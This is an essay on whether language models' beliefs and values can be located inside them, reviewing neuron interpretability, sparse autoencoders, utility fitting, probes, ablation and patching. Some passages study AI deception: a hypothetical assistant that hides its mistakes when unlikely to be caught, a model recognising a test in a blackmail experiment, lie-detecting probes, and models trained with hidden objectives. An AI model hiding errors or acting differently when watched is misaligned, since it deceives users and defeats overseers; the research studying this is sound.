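Researchers can at least test whether today's networks meet the conditions in the 1990 argument. One condition was that hidden units have no straightforward meaning. Until recently, most people who study the insides of language models thought this was broadly true of the models' neurons.

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually explained them by superposition. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out other explanations. A network could give every feature its own direction, at right angles to all the others, without lining those directions up with its neurons. Its neurons would then look polysemantic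 even though the network had enough dimensions for all its features.

Sparse autoencoders were the most popular solution. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the basic version, it computes

$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}$$

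where $\mathbf{x}$ is the original activations, $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of features and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. Each feature's direction is a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and researchers work out what the feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

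The features these tools find are candidates for the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist, since each can be active while others are not. But the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately, and it can also find apparently meaningful features in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A readable feature might come from patterns in the text or from the autoencoder, rather than from anything the network learned to use.

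### The return to neurons

In 2026, several research groups argued that the neurons had been readable all along. In January, Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, meaning that it takes no more neurons than autoencoder features to account for what the model does. They traced which neurons affect an answer without a second network, using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly.

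Nick Cammarata made the boldest case in October. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write some of the early research on polysemantic neurons. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic examples. Those examples came from InceptionV1, an image model with almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

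Cammarata gives rough estimates for the open language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately because each may have its own job. About 90% of these neuron halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

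Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and on what one considers a single job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) gives some support to this warning by describing the different tests researchers have used for a single job. They have required that a unit respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect a concept, have a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

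*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports three kinds of test on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts.

The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than any other. Finally, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict the neurons' behaviour. The judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted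 the judge's predicted activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

These results are strong evidence that many neurons have describable functions. They apply best when a neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### How far the result extends

Critics questioned whether sparse use of neurons makes a large model simple. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs at each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Within families of models without separate experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active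 expert untouched. With that expert's neurons included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

Even if someone could describe each of those 286,000 neurons in a sentence, the descriptions would not show which belief or desire the model was using. Researchers would first have to find out how the neurons work together.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises another problem. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on nonsense, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, or on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. Anyone who wants to know what a model values would be especially interested in such unusual cases.

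Researchers also disagree about whether there is superposition in transformer MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, hold the more traditional view that neurons contribute to several features. They add that even with a perfect list of features, some of the weights connecting them would be interference weights, which do nothing useful.

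This matters for beliefs because a model's lasting information is in its weights. A researcher might mistake a strong connection between two readable features for a stored belief when it is only a side effect of compression.

### One fact, many readable neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model stores facts separately. Most earlier researchers asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what the neuron then adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to put its output into words. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

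In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, shows why earlier descriptions could mislead. It is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are mostly unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it did not mention the name.

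To make a model get a fact wrong, however, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts by several interpretable paths. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they use such neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

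If these findings hold generally, language models do not meet the condition that hidden units lack straightforward meanings. The conditional argument of 1990 would then no longer clearly apply to them, though it would not be refuted. Readable neurons also weaken the reply about dispositions. A neuron's weights last, so it always has the disposition to add "John" in the right circumstances, but it does so only on some inputs. It is therefore a lasting state that can be active on one occasion and inactive on another, which Ramsey and colleagues thought a distributed network could not have.

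But the "John" neuron isn't a belief. It contributes the same name to a fact about software and a fact about the Bible, and would presumably do the same in a sentence denying that John wrote the Gospel. Switching it off might weaken the model's recall of both facts without removing either. To pass the test based on Henry's forgetting, researchers would have to remove everything that makes the model recall who wrote the fourth Gospel, while leaving its knowledge of John the Ripper intact. Attempts to edit single facts in trained models are a more direct test of whether this is possible.

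The experiments on Claude's J-space provide better evidence that a particular representation can play a role in a particular inference. Ramsey and colleagues thought that asking which representation Network A used had no clear meaning. For Claude, the question is meaningful and can be answered, because swapping "spider" for "ant" in the J-space changes its answer. However, the "spider" representation is only a temporary pattern of activation, so the swap does not show that Claude stores the belief that spiders have eight legs separately from its other beliefs.

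In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as Martin Davies defines it. Such knowledge may be something between a readable neuron and a full belief. Davies's definition requires, among other things, that one internal state be the common cause of a family of responses. If a model tacitly knows that Paris is the capital of France, the same state should be at work whether someone asks for the capital of France or for the country whose capital is Paris. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this definition, but Budding argues that some features of the transformer allow language models to meet it. Such a common cause could involve many neurons, and it could exist even if nobody could remove it without damaging other knowledge.

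None of these studies looked for desires, which are harder to identify because a concept can play many roles. A neuron that adds "chocolate" to the residual stream might be part of a preference for chocolate, an aversion to it, or a recipe. To show that a model has a desire like Alice's, researchers would need to find a state that pushes the model towards the same outcome in many different situations. They would then have to show that this state can drive a choice while a rival desire is present but has no effect, and that the rival can drive the choice once the state is removed.

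## Whether values need a location at all

Andy Clark's reply to the 1990 argument drew on interpretationism, the view that a system has an attitude if ascribing it is the best way to explain and predict what the system does. If this view is right about values, researchers could establish what a language model values without examining its internals.

### Dennett's chess program

Dennett gave the best-known example in *A Cure for the Common Code?*, a 1977 review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A designer of chess programs criticised a rival program because it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who knew about this tendency could expect to chase the queen around the board. But no line of the program meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from how the program's rules worked together.

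One can predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from the design of its program. One can also assume it wants to win and ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett calls the last method the intentional stance. It ignores how the machine works, and it is usually the only practical method for a human opponent.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that thoughts and desires are real causes of behaviour, and that they can cause something only if the system explicitly represents their content. *Covariance II* notes that he also took these representations to be language-like symbols, so a direction in a network's activations might not have satisfied him.

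Fodor could still accept the facts about the chess program, because he distinguished the rules a system follows from the information it applies them to. A rule can be built into the way the machine works, but the positions on the board need explicit representations because the program computes with them. If the program never consults a rule about the queen, it never has the thought that the queen should come out early, and its moves have other causes. Dennett therefore disagreed with Fodor about whether the designer had described a real attitude or only summarised the program's moves.

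On Fodor's distinction, the Sokoban network's tendency to take short routes is built in, like a chess program's tendency to bring its queen out, but the network's channels for the targets are explicit representations.

Dennett would accept that a chatbot really values honesty if people could reliably predict its answers across many conversations by assuming that it does. Fodor would want to find a representation with the right content and show that it causes the honest answers.

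### What ChatGPT wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman judge theories about a model's beliefs and desires by a combination of accuracy, precision and tractability. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a fake product review. The theory that the chatbot wants to produce text is accurate but too vague to predict its answer. A calculation from all its weights would be accurate and precise, but no person could do it by hand. The theory that it wants to help people without harming anyone gives a fairly definite prediction with little effort, though it will sometimes be wrong. If this theory had the best combination of the three, Goldstein and Lederman would count it as correct.

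Critics object that this standard ascribes mental states to AI systems too freely, as DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by speaking of "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as expressing the desire, whether or not it has a mind. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the prefix useful for saying that Claude "quasi-believes" in the importance of animal welfare. Saying "quasi-believes" instead of "believes" makes the claim more modest, but the evidence for it is the same.

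Language models raise a further problem because they can play many characters. Berger and Dung point out that playing a deceptive character and really being deceptive can look alike from the outside. They count it as some evidence that a model really has a character's desires if it behaves like that character in a wide range of situations. They also suggest testing whether the model's behaviour depends more on cues about which character to play or on incentives relevant to the supposed desire.

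Internal evidence could help too. In Gilg's study of task preferences in Google's Gemma, for example, a signal for how much the model liked a task changed when the model played an evil character. *Fictionalism about Personas* instead treats such characters as fictions the model generates. On that view, correctly describing the assistant's values would be like correctly describing a character in a novel.

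### A log of a system's goals and beliefs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes working out a system's attitudes from its internal workings as well as its behaviour. He wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would take in a network's weights, activations and surroundings, and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. The log for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning, is 80% confident that moving its queen to f8 will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move.

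A list of active concepts would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even a complete statement leaves open whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing it. The J-lens has the same limitation.

Chalmers distinguishes goals from beliefs largely by how the system uses a state. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. This is close to Dennett's view. Despite the 1990 argument, Chalmers thinks a network can have such attitudes even if nobody built it around separate beliefs and desires. In a broad sense, even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature.

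Other philosophers also combine the two kinds of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* treats a connection to action as one of the features an internal representation needs to count as a belief.

Current tools are far from producing the log that Chalmers wants. To train a probe for a belief, researchers need examples where they know the truth, such as which squares of a game board are occupied. They usually have no independent record of a system's goals. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than complete statements, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its answer.

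On Chalmers's account, an accurate log entry listing honesty as a lasting goal would count as finding the value. He would also like the log to include the mechanism responsible for each attitude where possible, but he treats this as an extension, so the log could be correct about a value that is spread throughout the network.

### How to calculate values from choices

Researchers can also measure a system's preferences without any evidence from inside it. The usual method is to fit a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A utility function fits perfectly only if the preferences are complete, meaning that the system can compare any two outcomes, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

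Language models often give different answers when someone repeats a question, so researchers fit probabilities. In a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are equal, Φ(0) gives 50%.

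Suppose researchers ask a model 100 times to choose between the discovery of a new species and receiving a kayak, and another 100 times to choose between the kayak and $10. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every variance be 0.5, so that the denominator of the fraction is 1.

| Choice | How often the model makes it | Difference in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| New species over kayak | 84% | 1.0 |
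| Kayak over $10 | 69% | 0.5 |

Only differences in utility affect the choices, so the zero point is arbitrary. If $10 has a utility of 0, the kayak has 0.5 and the new species 1.5. These utilities predict that the model would choose the new species over $10 with probability Φ(1.5), or about 93%, a comparison nobody has tested. If it usually chose the $10 instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could fit all three results.

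The same numbers also predict how the model should value gambles. If it maximises expected utility, a gamble with a 50% chance of the new species and a 50% chance of $10 should be worth (1.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.75, slightly more than the kayak.

This calculation does not require the network to store the number 1.5 anywhere. The four components in the yes-or-no example could produce choices that fit a utility function even though none of them represents how much an outcome is worth.

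### Utility functions for language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method on a large scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and asked models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The main text reports results for 18 open and 5 proprietary models, though an appendix lists 28 open ones.

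Larger models had more definite preferences, and a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The researchers also checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences. Random choices would make a quarter of these sets circular, but for the largest models the probability was below 1%.

The utilities also predicted some choices in other formats. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. These results are hard to explain if the answers to the original questions were arbitrary.

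Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to treat one Japanese life as worth about ten American ones. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, where *N* is the number of lives:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their *b* values. When *a* is 1, a difference of 2.3 makes the rate ten to one. When *a* is 0.1, a difference of 0.23 gives the same rate. With the variances in the kayak example, a model with that smaller difference would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time for equal numbers of lives. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one nationality, or that it slightly favours one and its choices depend little on the number of lives.

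Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it processed a description of that outcome. The probes worked better in larger models, where they predicted the models' choices almost as accurately as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The researchers conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

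The probes show that the models' activations carry information about which outcomes the models will choose. But the activations might represent only how pleasant an outcome sounds, or how people usually feel about it, and a probe could predict the choices from either. To show that the models use the information a probe detects, researchers would have to alter that information in the activations and see whether the choices change.

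The researchers changed one model's choices by simulating an assembly of American citizens and retraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match its votes. On questions the model had not seen in training, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So a model's preferences can be changed without knowing where they are. But on the open questions, this model named the option with the highest utility only 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% afterwards, so its utilities did not reliably predict its answers in a different format.

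### Whether the preferences depend on the question

A measured preference is of little use if it disappears when the question is reworded. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels of the options, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

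Some models tended to answer "A" or "B" regardless of which outcome had that label. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always answered "A" was counted as evenly split between the two outcomes. They argue that models use this habit to express indifference, since averaging made the utilities better at predicting other choices. This explanation is plausible, but the habit also means that the format can determine an individual answer even when the average looks stable.

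Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell were much more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which examined attempts to measure the cultural values of language models with surveys. They found that the results varied greatly with question format, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others. They also showed that forcing a model to choose can make it appear to value people of some nationalities more than others, even if it would mostly answer neutrally when given that option.

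Both sets of results could be correct. A model will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact under almost any wording, so a list that contains such different outcomes can easily produce high correlations between wordings. Those correlations are much weaker evidence that the model has a stable preference between saving lives in one country and saving lives in another. Rephrasing a forced choice also does not test what happens when the model is free not to choose.

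More recent work infers models' values from their answers to ordinary requests instead of asking them directly what they prefer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) uses 43,960 such requests, each of which brings two of 265 values into conflict. Another model judges which value the answer favours, and the researchers rank the values from these judgements. They found the rankings stable enough to track changes across the training stages of the open model Olmo 3. Values related to safety rose in the rankings when the model learned from example answers, then fell when it learned from comparisons between better and worse ones.

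But the same study found that many models' rankings largely reflected how often they refuse requests. A model that refuses to reproduce a copyrighted text is counted as valuing intellectual property, although it might refuse anything that looks risky. Even when the researchers wrote new requests that were unlikely to be refused, the rankings still partly followed the same pattern. A stable ranking can therefore be wrong about why a model makes its choices.

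### The same choices for different reasons

An invented example shows how serious this problem can be. Two networks work as office assistants, and each must decide whether to admit a mistake to its user. Both use the formula from the yes-or-no example to convert a score into a probability of admitting it. Network 1 always scores admitting the mistake at 3. Network 2 scores it at 10*p* − 2, where *p* is its estimate of the chance that someone will discover the mistake anyway. In every test, *p* happens to be 50%.

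| Chance of discovery | Network 1: score | Network 1: admits mistake | Network 2: score | Network 2: admits mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (every test) | 3 | 95% | 3 | 95% |
| 10% (never tested) | 3 | 95% | −1 | 27% |

Any method that uses only the test results must give the two networks the same utilities. Network 2 usually hides its mistakes when it is unlikely to be caught, so we can't conclude from these utilities that both networks value honesty.

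The example does not refute interpretationism. The networks would behave differently in some situations, and the best interpretation of each has to cover those situations too. Dennett could therefore say that only Network 1 values honesty. But researchers have to decide from a limited set of tests. They could find the difference by varying the chance of discovery, but only if they thought to do so. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did in the blackmail experiment.

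Researchers could use internal evidence to detect the difference without a new test situation. If they found Network 2's estimate of *p* and lowered it to 10% during an ordinary test, the network would start to hide its mistakes. A similar change would not affect Network 1. This would be good evidence about what each network would do in untested situations, provided the same mechanism still controls its behaviour there. Researchers cannot assume this, because another part of the network might affect the choice in those situations.

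Dennett and Fodor would still disagree about two networks that behaved identically in every situation. Dennett would have no reason to ascribe different values to them. Fodor could say that one acts on an explicit goal while the other merely has a tendency, like the chess program that brings its queen out early. The difference would also matter to anyone trying to retarget the networks, since only the first has a separate goal to replace.

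## What it takes to show that something is located

To tell the two office assistants apart from the inside, researchers would first have to find Network 2's estimate of the chance of discovery. If a team announced that it had, it might mean only that a classifier can read the estimate from the network's activations. It might also mean that the network relies on the estimate, or that changing it changes the network's decisions and little else. From weakest to strongest, the possible claims are:

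| Claim | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can decode the property | A probe predicts it, even on new kinds of data | The probe does the work itself, or reads something that merely accompanies the property |
| The network uses it | Removing it makes the network worse at a task | A backup hides the effect, or the removal damages other things |
| Changing it changes behaviour as predicted | Patching or steering | The change activates a pathway the network does not normally use |
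| Changing it changes nothing else | Tests of unrelated behaviour | The tests are too few or too easy |
| No other place or explanation fits as well | Comparison with rival explanations | There are too many rivals to check |

The utility probes of Mazeika and colleagues support only the claim that utilities can be decoded. Bush and colleagues went further by changing the Sokoban network's planned route and showing that the player followed the new one.

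### Why a probe can find what the network ignores

A probe will use anything in the activations that helps it predict its property, which may not be what the rest of the network uses. For example, a layer might have two units, one for the chance of discovery and one for the length of the user's message. If every connection leading out of the second unit has a weight of zero, a probe can still read the length perfectly, although that unit has no effect on what the network does.

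A probe can also learn a distinction that the network never computed. If the activations identify each word, a probe trained on enough examples can memorise which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how far a probe's accuracy reflects a network's representations rather than the probe's own memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo was not trained on these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

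A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. The choice of measure can also change which layer seems to contain a property. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but considerably more selective on the second.

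Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will work. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule out this explanation, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls.

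### Removing what the probe found

Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a Google model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was about 94% without any deletions. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

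| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy without them | BERT's accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

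BERT clearly used parts of speech. A probe could detect the start of a phrase far better than chance, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the property mattered. The results for grammatical relations show why it is necessary to delete random directions as a control. Deleting the relations ruined BERT's performance, but so did deleting 738 random directions, which is almost all of BERT's 768 dimensions.

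In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as BERT's training usually did, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did. A network can therefore use a property a little in one task and not at all in another. The method also removes only what linear probes can find, so the network might still hold the information in some other form.

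### Probes on new kinds of data

A probe for honesty would be most useful on lies that nobody has labelled, which may differ from the lies it was trained on. Researchers often evaluate such probes by the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. This probability is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that ranks every honest answer above every lie.

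In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and many also worked on other kinds. But a probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary types of true and false statement. Probes trained on other data, including some from earlier studies, failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind of data at once did well on all of them. Llama therefore has a general direction for truth, which the probes trained on narrower datasets had missed.

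A probe can fail because of a coincidence in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that give true answers to an ally and false ones to a rival. Two probes scored perfectly on new truthful answers, but when both were tested on the same set of conversations with a rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. When a model is truthful, the correct answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe can learn to read either. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive contexts, with a random code for the answers, scored 1.000 at the final layer.

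Limiting a probe's input may also help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recorded a model's activations as it played harmful and harmless characters. Probes that used only the main differences between these characters generalised better to new datasets than probes that used the raw activations.

### How a backup hides the effect of removal

Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important component look useless. Suppose an assistant admits a mistake if components A and B together contribute at least 1. A contributes 1 whenever there is a mistake. B comes later in the network and contributes 1 only if there is a mistake and A has contributed nothing. If A is removed, the assistant still admits the mistake because B contributes instead, even though A produces the admission when the network is intact.

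| Component removed | A contributes | B contributes | Total | Admits the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose component A alone performs a task in the intact network, and component B takes over if A is removed. Removing either one by itself doesn't change the network's output, so someone who tested components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing components in pairs would reveal the mistake, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and even removing both A and B may change nothing if B has a backup of its own.

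Real language models compensate in a similar way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined how the 7-billion-parameter model Chinchilla recalls facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, the effect of another increased. Chinchilla's training did not use dropout, a method that randomly switches units off, which some had suspected was the source of the ability to compensate.

Compensation can come from a component with a different job from the one removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before it reaches other components. Removing an attention head can change the scale of the stream, and LayerNorm then amplifies the remaining contributions. In one small model, the researchers removed a head so late in the network that only LayerNorm could have compensated. How much a model's output changes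 after an ablation is therefore a poor measure of what the missing part normally contributes.

### How a patch can create its own effect

Patching looks more convincing, because it can make a network behave as if one particular fact were different. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen even when the patched direction is not the one the network uses. Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units:

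$$\mathbf{h}=(x,\;0,\;x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first copies the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose that the input is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run where the input was 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But the researcher could instead patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch divides this difference equally between the two units, adding 2 to each:

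$$\mathbf{h}=(1,\;0,\;1)\;\rightarrow\;(3,\;2,\;1),\qquad y=2\cdot 2+1\cdot 1=5$$

The output again matches the researcher's prediction exactly, although neither unit affected the original answer. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the runs, and the dormant unit passed it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2. The model has to finish a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then describes John giving some milk to someone, and it correctly answers "Mary". Earlier research had shown that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. An MLP layer between them seems to contribute almost nothing. The researchers trained one direction in that layer, and another in the residual stream, to reverse the signal when patched. They measured how far each patch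 reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name was more likely on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in log-odds | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
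| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the layer's output weights ignore. Removing that part should make no difference if the direction carries a signal the model really uses. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because they have more neurons than outputs. This layer has 3,072 activations feeding into 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues think the illusion also helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it.

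Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the three-unit network, because one can rotate the coordinates used to describe the hidden layer so that the illusory direction carries the signal. In GPT-2, this rotation would require mixing activations from different components, so treating the illusory direction as the real one is much less natural.

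*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports Wu and colleagues' reply that the effects of such patches can still be meaningful. This is reasonable if the aim is only to control a model, but finding out what the model values requires knowing which pathway it uses when nobody interferes. *Whose Effect Is It?* adds that patching even the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so the training that found the direction may have exaggerated its importance.

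### Checking for side effects

Researchers should be able to change a functionally discrete value without changing much else. Overlapping directions make this difficult. In the triangle of three features, for example, removing B's direction also weakened the reading for A. If suppressing a model's concern for honesty also made the model worse at arithmetic, the researchers would probably have damaged something more general.

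*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a precise intervention. The researchers added small trained modules that gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to each objective. Suppressing these features while the model wrote its answer cut the rate at which it pursued the objective from 1.000 to 0.000. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt did not work, even at four times the strength.

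On matched control prompts, the rate was 0.000 both before and after suppression, so suppression did not bring out the objective there. But a model could pass the same test while becoming worse at almost everything. To show that nothing else changed, researchers would also have to measure the model's other abilities and preferences.

### Many explanations for one network

Even when an intervention is precise, a different explanation may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check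 separately for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1", and output 1 if either is present.

The researchers looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed, and found 85 that did it perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways of assigning logical operations such as AND and OR to its units that fit the units' activations, and found 536 on average. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. Both procedures fit perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

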